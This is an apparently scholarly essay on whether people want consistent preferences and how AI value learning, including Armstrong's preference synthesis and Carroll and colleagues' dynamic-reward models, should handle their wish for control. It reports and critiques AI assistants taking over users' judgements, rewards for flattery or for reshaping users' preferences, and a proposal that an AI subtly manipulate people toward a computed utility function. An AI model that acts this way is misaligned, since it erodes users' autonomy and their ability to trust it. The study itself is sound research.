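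Suh's result comes from two fairly small groups of students, and it concerns how people see themselves, not which preferences they want to have. A Korean student who behaves differently with friends and parents may still have a complete ranking of careers. We also can't infer from the averages what any particular Korean or American wants. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that becoming more consistent would benefit everyone equally. Research on personality change has a similar limitation, since it comes largely from the United States, as Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues point out in *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* They extended it to 13,278 students on six continents.

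### Whether people would give the same answer later

Medaglia and colleagues and Immordino and colleagues each surveyed people only once, so their results can show how many people refuse a change today, but not whether the same people would refuse it next year. Testing whether a preference is stable requires asking the same people again, because the overall percentage could stay the same while many individuals switched in each direction. This happened when Humphrey and Kruse's subjects read arguments about the sure-thing principle.

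Greaner and Penner (1982), in *The Reliability and Validity of Bem and Allen's Measure of Cross-Situational Consistency*, asked people twice how consistent they were in general and in their academic behaviour. Their first and second answers agreed poorly. The same people gave much steadier answers to a questionnaire about self-monitoring, the tendency to adapt one's behaviour to the social situation.

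These people therefore didn't answer every questionnaire carelessly. Either they had no settled view of their own consistency, or the questions were a poor way to discover it. Under either explanation, we still don't know whether they wanted to be consistent, since someone can be unsure how consistent they are and still be sure that nobody should interfere. But many people may wish to stay as they are, and what they are then wishing for depends on what they believe they are like. Someone who has this wish all year, but sees themselves as torn in March and single-minded in June, would want to preserve different things in those two months.

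A better test would describe a specific change, such as a treatment that settles a person's conflict between two careers, ask whether they would accept it, and ask again several months later. It would also have to record whether the conflict had changed. Someone who refuses in March and accepts in June may have changed their mind about being altered or may only be tired of hesitating, and a system that treated the two as equivalent could wrongly record a temporary mood as a new value.

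### Binding oneself to a plan

People sometimes take steps to make themselves stick to a plan. For example, someone who expects to skip the gym might give a friend 100 euros, to be returned only if they go eight times that month. Economists call this a commitment device. It seems to show that the person wants to be consistent and is willing to risk money for it.

But the number of people who use such devices is a poor measure of how many want to be consistent agents. The deposit changes what the person does without removing either of the conflicting wants. On a wet evening they would still rather stay at home, and they exercise only because they don't want to lose 100 euros. When the month ends, they may be as torn about exercise as before. This is closer to what Bratman calls self-management, as when Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, than to settling what one cares about.

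Using a commitment device also puts the earlier self's preferences ahead of the later self's, which may not be justified. In Armstrong's hundred-year case, the person could sign a contract at forty that stopped them from living past a hundred. Their behaviour would then fit their original plan, but at ninety-nine they would want another year and might bitterly regret signing. Someone may refuse such a contract because they expect to have good reasons later that they can't foresee now.

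People's decisions about commitment devices also depend on their beliefs. Someone who is sure they will go to the gym anyway has no need for a deposit, however much they value consistency. Someone who overestimates how well the deposit will work may agree to it and lose the money. Others may agree because they can tell that the person offering it hopes they will. Users also choose the goal, penalty and end date themselves, so part of the appeal may be having control. Someone could therefore use commitment devices regularly and still object strongly to an AI that tried to make their preferences consistent.

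### Handing judgement to an AI assistant

Conversations with AI assistants provide evidence about decisions that matter more to people than a gamble or a gym visit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised common patterns.

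Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, regularly asking Claude whether one is a good person would be rated moderate, and systematically leaving moral judgements to it would be rated severe. For actions, the scale ranges from getting occasional advice on minor decisions to handing over many decisions in different areas of life.

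Severe cases of each of the three types were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. These figures are approximate because the classifier's ratings were usually within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which still allows it to confuse a mild case with a moderate one.

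In the conversations about value judgements, almost all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few argued with the answer. Claude sometimes called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic and said that the user should leave. If Sergio, who half loves David and half wants to leave him, got such an answer, Claude's description of David might end Sergio's ambivalence. As in the hundred-year case, he might have come to the opposite view if he had heard the opposite advice first. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this, since they could not see what users would have done otherwise.

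Their figures also don't show how often people gave up judgement against their own wishes. They point out that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that adults sometimes choose to do it. They count it as disempowering only if the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit the person's own values. A conversation seldom reveals whether this has happened. They also assume that people must discover their values for themselves. Many people would agree, but someone who sincerely wanted to leave moral questions to a trusted adviser would not.

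### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had given Claude's responses a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average, whether the distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions. They suggest that people may be favouring their short-term preferences over their long-term interests, but allow that people may have a robust desire to defer. Such a desire would not be surprising, since some people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment would pay to have a stranger choose for them.

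We can't infer from the ratings how strong this desire is. People who leave feedback may differ from those who don't. The feedback also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have enjoyed the sympathy and been indifferent to the verdict. Nobody showed users an alternative response that helped them work out their own view, so we don't know which response they would have rated higher.

There were no later ratings of the same conversations either. The closest evidence is regret that some users expressed before a conversation ended. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me", which is an objection to losing authorship as well as to the result. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018% of the December conversations.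 The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to say so.

In the feedback data, conversations with signs of such actions, or of value judgements that didn't fit the user's own values, received much lower ratings than average. This is partly because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. But people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and gave higher ratings than average. Their approval isn't evidence that the change was good for them, for the reason Carlsmith gives about brainwashing.

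The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. We can't tell from this trend whether anyone became less attached to making their own decisions, because Sharma and colleagues didn't follow individuals from one conversation to the next. They also couldn't separate several possible causes, including new models, a change in who was leaving feedback, and users becoming more comfortable asking for personal advice.

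Developers often use people's ratings to train a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and helps to shape an assistant's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Disempowering responses were about as common among those selected as among the responses overall, so the model neither strongly encouraged assistants to take over people's judgement nor reliably discouraged them from doing so.

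### How assistants respond to requests to decide

*HumanAgencyBench* tests assistants' behaviour using 3,000 messages from simulated users. In one group of tests, the simulated user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, says they will act on the answer, and gives a reason why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress. The assistant scores highly if it leaves the decision to the user. Other tests reward assistants for asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, helping people learn without simply giving them the answer, and keeping appropriate social boundaries.

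Support for human agency was low to moderate across 25 language models. This finding is about the assistants rather than their users, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose which behaviours to reward. The researchers acknowledge that some people may prefer assistants with lower scores. The feedback on Claude suggests that some do, since users tended to approve of conversations in which they handed over decisions.

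Anthropic's models supported agency best overall, but they were the worst at respecting unusual values that cost the user money, such as a concern with palindromes. A person who would rather stay torn between two careers than settle on the better-paid one also has an unusual wish that costs them money, so an assistant with this tendency might well try to talk them out of it.

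## Inferring and combining agency preferences in value learning

An assistant that talks someone out of staying torn treats their wish to stay torn as a mistake. A system that learns values from people's choices also has to distinguish values from mistakes, and the choices may not contain enough information to do it. Suppose Sally, who is torn between philosophy and charity, declines a treatment that would make her choices consistent. Her refusal alone wouldn't show whether she is rational and values deciding for herself, or places no value on this and declines out of status quo bias. If it is bias, she might be better off with the treatment by her own standards.

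### Values and biases that predict the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in general. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation according to what the person values. The planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

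Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the human's whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Sally's behaviour is therefore compatible with her valuing her agency, caring nothing about it, or hating it.

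The clinic could change the default, so that Sally gets the treatment unless she opts out. If she merely sticks with the default, she will do nothing, whereas if she values her agency, she will opt out. This test is useful, but opting out would rule out only the simplest kind of bias. Sally might instead have an irrational fear of interference that makes her opt out of something she would value. A further experiment could test for that fear, but by the theorem, some combination of bias and indifference to agency will fit the results of every possible experiment.

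Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can compute the policy from them, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this limit, because a short program can construct each of them from the policy:

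- Sally values nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- Whatever Sally does is what she values most at that moment, so she never makes a mistake.
- Whatever Sally does is what she values least at that moment, so she is always mistaken.

If *p* and *R* explain Sally's behaviour, so do −*p* and −*R*, which describe someone who has the opposite values and acts against them. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the explanation that Sally values her agency and acts accordingly is about as complex as the explanation that she hates it and reliably acts against her own wishes.

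A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of Sally's biases is in each situation, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need figures for all such effects. It would also need a standard of rationality, which people disagree about, as they did about Allais's gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are probably much more complex than the absurd ones.

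One of the two explanations of Sally's refusal, agency or bias, may well be shorter than the other. But if the shortest explanations include the one on which she always does what she least wants, being shorter is little reason to think an explanation correct. A wrong guess could also lead to a bad outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and co-authors, which implies that whatever the AI does, under some reward function it cannot rule out, it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

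To make progress, the designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

A small change in these assumptions can reverse the conclusion about Sally. Many existing methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Sally declines nine offers out of ten, such a method will infer that declining is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than accepting. But if the designer also assumes that status quo bias adds 3 units to the appeal of whatever she already has, the same choices imply that accepting is worth 0.8 units more to her than declining.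 The method then treats her agency preference as an error, even though there is no new evidence about her.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is useful partly because it makes an assumption of this kind explicit, by setting a standard for when to suspect status quo bias. Someone who accepts that standard can use Sally's answers as evidence of bias, but her answers cannot prove that the standard is correct.

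### Looking for preferences in people's thoughts

The theorem concerns behaviour, and two people who behave identically may be thinking different things. Armstrong relied on this in his 2019 research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a single utility function. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the AI would first find the pieces of preference in a person's internal models of the world, then combine them. He said people tend to have strong opinions about how to combine the pieces, but that finding them matters more.

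Armstrong uses the term "partial preference" for a comparison that someone makes in their mind between two situations that differ in one respect, as when they avoid an alley for fear of being mugged. Sally might imagine being free of indecision and like the idea, then imagine that somebody else had made the decision for her and hate it. Both are partial preferences, and they can conflict without either being a mistake.

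Armstrong accepts that counting these mental comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. But the assumption helps interpret her refusal, which is evidence of an agency preference if she declined because she pictured losing control of her life, and of something else if she had no such thought and just couldn't face the paperwork. The AI would need to find out what she was thinking, and Armstrong suggests using people's own statements when they are likely to be truthful about their internal models.

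At any given moment, people are thinking about very few of the things they might care about, so the AI has to consider what they would think if someone asked them. Armstrong limits the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", questions short enough not to put the person in an unusual frame of mind. A longer conversation could create the preference it appeared to reveal, as in the hundred-year case. For the same reason, he is wary of conditional meta-preferences, such as wanting to adopt any view one hears a convincing argument for. An AI that gave that preference full weight could introduce any conclusion through a long enough argument.

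Even a short question can influence the answer. An earlier post of Armstrong's, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if they first read that "lazy people can cheat" this way, but not if they first read that "efficient people can optimise" with it. The post proposes that the AI should average over the futures in which the person would form a view without undue influence from the AI. If Sally would become strongly opposed to the treatment in half of these futures and indifferent in the rest, the AI would act on a mild opposition that she would not hold in any of them. The post acknowledges that the person will live in only one of those futures, where the AI will be pursuing a value they don't hold.

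Each partial preference also has a weight, which represents how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, because people's concepts may break down there. Becoming a fully consistent agent is such a situation, so this rule would weaken both Sally's objection to it and any enthusiasm she has for it. He would also give extreme and ambiguous situations a slightly negative value of their own, which slightly favours leaving her as she is.

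In the interview, Armstrong said that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with. He expects an AI can handle most contradictions by weighting the conflicting preferences and adding them together, since some compromise is nearly always available. But where a person has no preference, the AI has to supply one.

*Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example of the method, shows what this can involve. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs that arrive on a conveyor belt. It dislikes objects moving along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg being on the belt and being anywhere else. The method fills this gap by giving the two groups of situations the same average value. As a result, an egg near the start of the belt gets a positive score, although nothing in the robot's preferences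 suggests that an egg should be there.

If Sally couldn't compare a life in philosophy with a life spent earning money for charity, the same step would make the two equal on average. A slightly higher salary would then decide between an average example of each life, although it wouldn't decide the matter for Sally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise utility functions in general for not accounting for the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Here the method loses Sally's inability to compare the two lives before any meta-preference could protect it.

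Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he favours utility functions because he wants the result to be stable, not because he particularly admires them. He believes that preferences of any other form lose value and tend to drift until they become utility functions. Thornley's work on incomplete preferences gives reasons to doubt this. Armstrong also expects people to push themselves towards utility functions once they can control their own minds better, roughly the opposite of what the 2017 commenter predicted.

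But Armstrong doesn't think people should keep refining their preferences until everything fits together. Someone can easily reach this state, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, by having very simple preferences or by caring about everything equally. He thinks the risk of losing something valuable along the way far outweighs the gain in elegance, so he is trying to produce a consistent description of a person that keeps as much of their inconsistency as possible.

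### A wish for consistency and a wish against it

Armstrong separates preferences about what kind of person one is, which he calls identity preferences, from preferences about the world. For example, wanting to understand black holes oneself is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He also gives meta-preferences the separate role of raising or lowering the weights of the preferences below them, though they cannot make a weight negative. One of his examples is "I want to have consistent preferences".

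Suppose Sally has this wish with a weight of 3, and cares about philosophy with a weight of 6 and charity with a weight of 5. It isn't obvious what the AI should do, because the wish doesn't specify which of the other weights to change. Two wishes in the toy model could serve as precedents.

The robot wants its preferences about cubes to mirror its preferences about eggs. This wish has a weight of 1, and it moves the robot's main preference about cubes from 20 to 19 and the corresponding one about eggs from 17 to 18. If Sally's wish worked this way, philosophy and charity would each end up with a weight of 5.5, which would make her preferences tidier but leave her more evenly torn between the two.

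The robot also wants only its preferences about bins to matter. This wish has a weight of 2, which is enough to eliminate two preferences about the conveyor belt with weights of 2 and 1. If Sally's wish lowered the weaker of her two wants, the weight of charity would fall from 5 to 2. A wish for consistency with a weight of 5 or more would eliminate charity altogether, even though she may only have meant that she was tired of changing her mind.

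Now suppose Sally also has an opposing wish, with a weight of 4, that nobody replace her conflicting wants with a single ranking. Armstrong's method combines meta-preferences of the same level before applying them. The two wishes leave a net weight of 1 against consistency, so charity stays at 5. If their weights were swapped, the net weight would be 1 in favour, and charity would fall only to 4. A meta-preference's authority is thus a matter of degree in this method, and Armstrong says that a weak one need not override a strong lower-level preference. This partly answers Carlsmith's complaint that a desire doesn't gain authority merely by being about another desire.

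Whichever wish prevails, though, the method produces a utility function. Armstrong allows meta-preferences to affect how the AI combines a person's preferences, for instance by giving extra weight to simple ones. He doesn't allow them to determine the form of the result, so a person cannot require their final utility function to be simple. By the same rule, Sally could not require the AI to describe her without a single ranking. She could still have an identity preference for remaining torn, which the utility function would take into account. Most people would probably mind being changed much more than being described by a single ranking, so this may be an acceptable compromise.

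Another reason Armstrong limits meta-preferences is that some could strengthen themselves. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it would gain weight if it gave extra weight to whatever is simple. A wish for consistency might do the same by favouring whichever preferences fit well with it. To prevent this, he ranks meta-preferences and lets each affect only those below it.

### Adding scores or taking the smooth minimum

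Once the AI has weighted Sally's preferences, it has to combine them. Suppose it gives each option one score for satisfying her preferences about the world and another for satisfying her identity preferences. Remaking her would get her more of what she wants in the world, but make her less like the person she wants to be.

| Option | World preferences | Identity preferences | Sum | Smooth minimum |
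|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Sally as she is | 6 | 8 | 14 | 5.87 |
| Make her consistent | 10 | 5 | 15 | 4.99 |

If the AI adds the scores, it will remake her, by 15 to 14. Adding works well for some preferences. Armstrong is content to weigh reducing poverty against reducing the risk of human extinction this way, even if all his effort then goes to one of them. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and would certainly complain if he never did one of these again. For preferences like these, and for identity preferences generally, he suggests a smooth minimum.

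The smooth minimum of two scores *a* and *b* is −ln(e^(−*a*) + e^(−*b*)). It is always slightly below the lower score, and raising the higher score changes it very little. Leaving Sally alone scores −ln(e^(−6) + e^(−8)), or about 5.87. Remaking her scores −ln(e^(−10) + e^(−5)), or about 4.99, because the 10 cannot make up for the 5. The AI now leaves her alone, although it has learned nothing new about her. Armstrong has also used a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the lower score, which also favours leaving her alone, by 6.24 to 5.03.

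The designer also chooses how sharply the rule focuses on the lower score, which can change the decision. To adjust this, the AI can multiply both scores by a number λ before applying the formula, then divide the result by λ. When λ is below about 0.2, the smooth minimum behaves enough like a sum that the AI remakes Sally after all.

The AI must also choose where to put zero on each preference scale. If it adds 4 points to both identity scores, the sums become 18 and 19, with the same gap as before. But the smooth minimum becomes 6.00 for leaving Sally alone and 8.69 for remaking her, which reverses the decision. To use the smooth minimum, the AI therefore needs a meaningful zero for each kind of preference. Armstrong suggests that people's own idea of the status quo is relevant to setting it, but this might bring back the status quo bias that the AI was trying to separate from Sally's values.

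The scale of the scores also matters, even for addition. If identity preferences count for one and a half times as much, leaving Sally alone gets 6 + 12 = 18 and remaking her gets 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, so addition now favours leaving her alone. The smooth minimum doesn't always favour leaving people unchanged, because it depends mostly on whichever score is lowest. If staying torn harmed Sally so much that her world score fell from 6 to 3, the smooth minimum would favour remaking her, by 4.99 to 2.99.

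*Relative exchange rate between preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, argues that designers shouldn't settle the combining rule in advance. The AI should copy the way people actually trade their preferences off against each other, smooth out the noise, and respect any limits set by their meta-preferences. The experiments and surveys suggest that the way people make these trade-offs varies. Some of the students in Owens and colleagues' quiz experiment put a fixed price on control, as we would expect if they were adding their preferences together. Other people told Immordino and colleagues that they would refuse a technology whatever the benefit. Their answers fit a minimum better, where no gain in the world can compensate for a loss of identity.

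These people faced different decisions, and many of the refusals may have been less firm than they sounded. The post also assumes that the AI can work out what trade-offs people would make in situations very different from their present ones, which Armstrong regards as a separate problem. Nobody has yet been in Sally's situation, so there is no relevant behaviour to copy.

### When people reject whatever the AI computes

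Suppose the AI presents Sally with its account of what she really prefers. She may well reject it, and she might have rejected any other account too. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone has at least a weak tendency to reject values that someone else has worked out for them. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* he calls this "You're not the boss of me!" and says he isn't sure how to resolve it. It is a kind of paradox, because a complete account of Sally's preferences would have to include her rejection of the account.

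The post suggests ignoring Sally's disagreement if it would be equally strong whatever the AI computed, and otherwise trading it off against her other values. If she had a 3-point objection to each option, the summed scores would fall from 14 to 11 for leaving her alone and from 15 to 12 for remaking her, and the AI would still remake her. If she had a 3-point objection to being remade but only a 1-point objection to being left alone, the totals would be 12 for remaking her and 13 for leaving her alone, so the AI would leave her alone.

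This works for choosing between utility functions that the AI has computed. But an objection that applies equally to all of them is still a reason to use none of them. Sally may want the AI to answer her questions and otherwise leave her to live her life, and an AI that only compares the utility functions it has computed will never consider this. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for it, since people's extrapolated volitions can include a wish that the AI not implement them.

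Armstrong describes the objection more exactly in his agenda. People may object only to how someone imposed the result on them, and not to the result itself. He expects that their other preferences would stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them to want what it has computed. He offers two suggestions for what the AI should do when they say no.

One option is to involve people in constructing their own utility functions. The AI could produce a first version and refine it with them, which would make them more willing to accept it. This would respect a wish to direct one's own changes, provided the person could really alter the result. It might also produce a different result, because people form preferences while they discuss them. Armstrong can accept this more easily than most, since he doesn't believe there is a single correct utility function to discover.

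Armstrong also suggests, much more tentatively, that if we were confident the utility function was fairly safe, we might want the AI to manipulate the person's preferences subtly towards it. When a commenter asked why anyone would want this, Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, so if an AI told them what they truly preferred, they would probably say no and insist on something subtly different. The commenter asked whether the manipulation was meant to offset these rebellious impulses, and proposed letting people have them and change their utility function if they thought they wanted to. The commenter reasoned that people might learn over time that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them well, but if they discovered that it was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

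Manipulation has a more basic problem, which applies even if nobody ever discovers it. Sally objected to having her values settled for her, and manipulating her would do that. She would stop objecting, but as Carlsmith's paperclip example shows, her later approval would be no evidence that the utility function was right. An AI that gave her identity preferences any real weight should count this as a serious loss.

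### Outsourced minds and moral growth

Armstrong also worries that identity preferences and meta-preferences may not capture everything that matters about being a particular person. He mentions Nick Bostrom's scenario in which people hand over more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing of them is left. Each step might satisfy their preferences. Sally could let an AI choose her career, then her friends, then her opinions, and be content with every choice. An AI that checked only whether she was getting what she wanted would not detect a problem.

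A preference for making one's own decisions would slow this down, but not everyone has one. Armstrong therefore thinks we need to work out separately what human identity consists of, in case people's preferences do not protect it.

Many people also see moral growth as part of who they are, which is hard to reconcile with a stable utility function. Such a function can easily include growth in skill and knowledge, and learning facts can look very much like moral learning. For example, someone might want to be an anarchist only if anarchism makes people flourish. Learning whether it does could change their politics without changing their underlying values.

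Growth that changes the underlying values is harder to include. Armstrong considers programming people's values to become gradually less selfish, but this strikes him as a cheat, because we would already know who they were going to be. The alternative is to let values change freely within certain limits, though time and resources spent on one set of values may then be wasted under the next. He thinks some people would willingly accept this waste, and that designers may have to build room for such change into the method, since it is unlikely to emerge by itself.

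Sally's case shows why an open future might be worth giving something up for. She may want to settle the conflict between philosophy and charity herself, over many years, without anyone working out the answer in advance. An AI could let her do this while still pursuing the utility function it computed when she was thirty. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* notes that the real difficulty arises if someone wants to grow and also wants the AI to follow whatever values emerge. Sally would presumably want both.

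### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner, who wrote the post about the thermostat, argues in *The AI is the model* that humans have no "One True Utility Function", so Sally has no true wants to discover. To see her as wanting anything, we have to describe her at a suitable level of abstraction, and no level is uniquely correct. We could describe her in terms of atoms, never mention wants, and still predict that she will decline the treatment. Likewise, one person can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin and another can describe the addict as not wanting it, while both agree about everything the addict does.

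If every account of a person's preferences depends on a choice of model, we need a way to choose. According to *Goodhart*, a later post by Steiner, we should do this by learning how people want to be modelled, rather than by deriving a model from principles that take no account of humans.

On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether Sally values her agency or is biased. The AI should find out how she regards her refusal. She might see her reluctance as part of who she is, in which case the AI should model it as a value. Or she might see it as inertia, like failing to cancel a subscription, and want the AI to discount it. The AI still relies on a normative assumption, so this doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the assumption now comes largely from Sally rather than the designer.

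Under the same approach, the identity scores of 8 and 5 would be features of a model of Sally rather than measurements of something inside her. To decide how to combine the scores, the AI would have to learn whether she wants to be modelled as someone who would trade her agency for other benefits. If she does, it could add them; otherwise, something closer to a minimum would represent her better.

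Armstrong agrees with much of this. He speaks of synthesising a utility function because he doesn't think the AI would be discovering one. He and Steiner disagree mainly about how much of the process to design by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Steiner compares the agenda to early work on image recognition, in which researchers spent years designing features that people could understand. The approach that eventually worked used bigger models, more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. He suspects that carefully arranged layers of preferences and meta-preferences will be superseded in the same way.

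Steiner also distrusts what people say about how an AI should reason about their values, because following it would often be disastrous. This concern applies to "I want to have consistent preferences", which someone could easily agree with because it sounds sensible, without having thought about which of their wants they would lose. Armstrong's method might then eliminate one of those wants based on that agreement.

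But people's views about how they want to be modelled are open to the same objection. Sally may describe her refusal as principled because that is flattering. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Relying on these views also creates a circularity like the one Carlsmith found in using idealised attitudes to choose an idealisation procedure. The AI needs some model of Sally to interpret what she says about how to model her, and a different starting model might lead to a different result.

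One commenter under Steiner's critique thought that ordinary machine learning could solve most of the problem. The AI would generate every reasonable interpretation of what someone wants, find cases where the interpretations conflict, and ask the person about them until few interpretations remained. For Sally, one such case would be the treatment she gets unless she opts out. Steiner replied that people often give contradictory answers about situations far from everyday life, sometimes just to preserve their self-image.

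He also gave an example of how two descriptions of a preference can come to imply different decisions. Today, wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to stay in their present condition lead to much the same decisions. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might be glad to become a cyborg, while someone attached to their present organs would refuse. Wanting to make one's own decisions could be ambiguous in the same way. At present, Sally can only make her own decisions with the mind she has. If a treatment could change that mind and leave her in charge of everything afterwards, she would have to consider whether she had cared about deciding with her present mind or about being in charge, and she may never have had a reason to distinguish them.

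The AI's values might be hard to inspect under Steiner's approach. In *The AI is the model*, he argues that a utility function over whole histories of the world would be too large to write down, so the AI would have to keep consulting its model of people as it planned, and its values would be spread throughout the system. Sally could in principle look up how much weight an AI using Armstrong's method gave to her wish to stay torn, and complain if it was too low. With Steiner's approach, there might be no single number to look up, so she would have to judge the AI by how it treated her.

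Neither approach can treat Sally as a fixed object that the AI observes. When the AI asks how she wants it to model her, it gives her a reason to form a view, which she may then act on for years. Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment research should start from this fact. They model people's preferences as several layers that change through interaction with AI systems, and treat alignment as the problem of guiding those changes well. An AI built on that basis would have to take responsibility for how its question affects whether Sally wants to stay as she is.

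## Value learning when the system can change the preferences it learns

An assistant scored on its user's satisfaction can raise its score by serving the user's preferences or by replacing them with ones that are easier to serve. Whether a user's wish for control persists under the assistant's influence therefore depends partly on the user and partly on the objective that designers give the assistant.

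### Preferences as part of the state

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the action affects which state comes next. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace this single rule with a set of them, one for each "cognitive state" a person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

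In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can change the person as well as the world. If the world is in state *s*, the person is in state θ, and the system takes action *a*, then *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to θ′. The person may score the same event differently before and after a change, so the designer must decide which version's scores to use.

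### Ten steps with an assistant

Suppose an assistant works with a user for ten steps, and at each step it can either leave a decision to the user or make it for them. The user prefers to choose for themselves, so they give a step a score of 2 if they decide and 0 if the assistant does. But the first time the assistant makes a decision, the user's preferences change permanently. From then on, they give a step a score of 1 if they decide and 3 if the assistant does.

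| Preferences used for scoring | Leave every decision to the user | Take over every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the start | 20 | 0 |
| Those the user has at each moment | 20 | 27 |
| Those the user has at the end | 20 | 30 |

If the assistant never takes over, the user's preferences never change, so all three methods give each of the ten steps 2 points, for a total of 20. If it always takes over, scoring by the user's original preferences gives every step 0. Scoring each step by the user's preferences at the time gives 0 for the first step and 3 for each of the other nine, for a total of 27. Scoring by the user's final preferences gives all ten steps 3 points, for a total of 30, even though the user disliked the first step at the time.

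Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods approximate these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period is close to scoring by the preferences of the moment, because users click according to what they want at the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's finished responses, which is closer to scoring by final preferences. This may reward a model for winning raters over by flattery or by hiding information.

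A designer might try to remove the incentive by making the assistant short-sighted. When the assistant is scored by the user's preferences at each moment, taking over earns nothing at first, and its total first exceeds that of leaving the user alone at the fourth step, by 9 points to 8. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the long-run average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it.

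Making the assistant short-sighted doesn't prevent takeover if the first step is attractive. If the user scored the first step after takeover 2.5 because it spared them a tedious chore, an assistant that looked only one step ahead would take over immediately. Takeover also scores better over a single step under the user's final preferences, since the changed user scores that step 3.

Using initial preferences protects this user, but it would also preserve any earlier change. If an earlier assistant had changed the user before the ten steps began, their initial preferences would favour continued takeover by 30 to 10. If the user came to prefer independence again halfway through, the assistant would have reason to reverse that.

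Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead them to reject those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Someone who longs to become perfectly consistent could likewise hate being consistent once they achieved it.

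Under one classification, coherent extrapolated volition is an objective that privileges one set of preferences over all others. If extrapolation showed that the user would want to decide for themselves, takeover would score 0 and the alternative 20. But the extrapolation may start from a person whom an AI has already influenced.

### Why the numbers cannot settle the matter

Carroll and colleagues use two examples to show why the model can't justify excluding the changed user's preferences on the grounds that the assistant produced them. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want until they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want nudges until they have energised her, after which she approves of them even for times when she is tired.

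The two examples have identical states, actions, probabilities and scores. Most people would side with the original Bob, but many would side with the energised Diana. The ten-step example could likewise describe either a user who loses their independence or a patient who learns to trust a good doctor. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how the change happened and what the person thinks of that kind of change.

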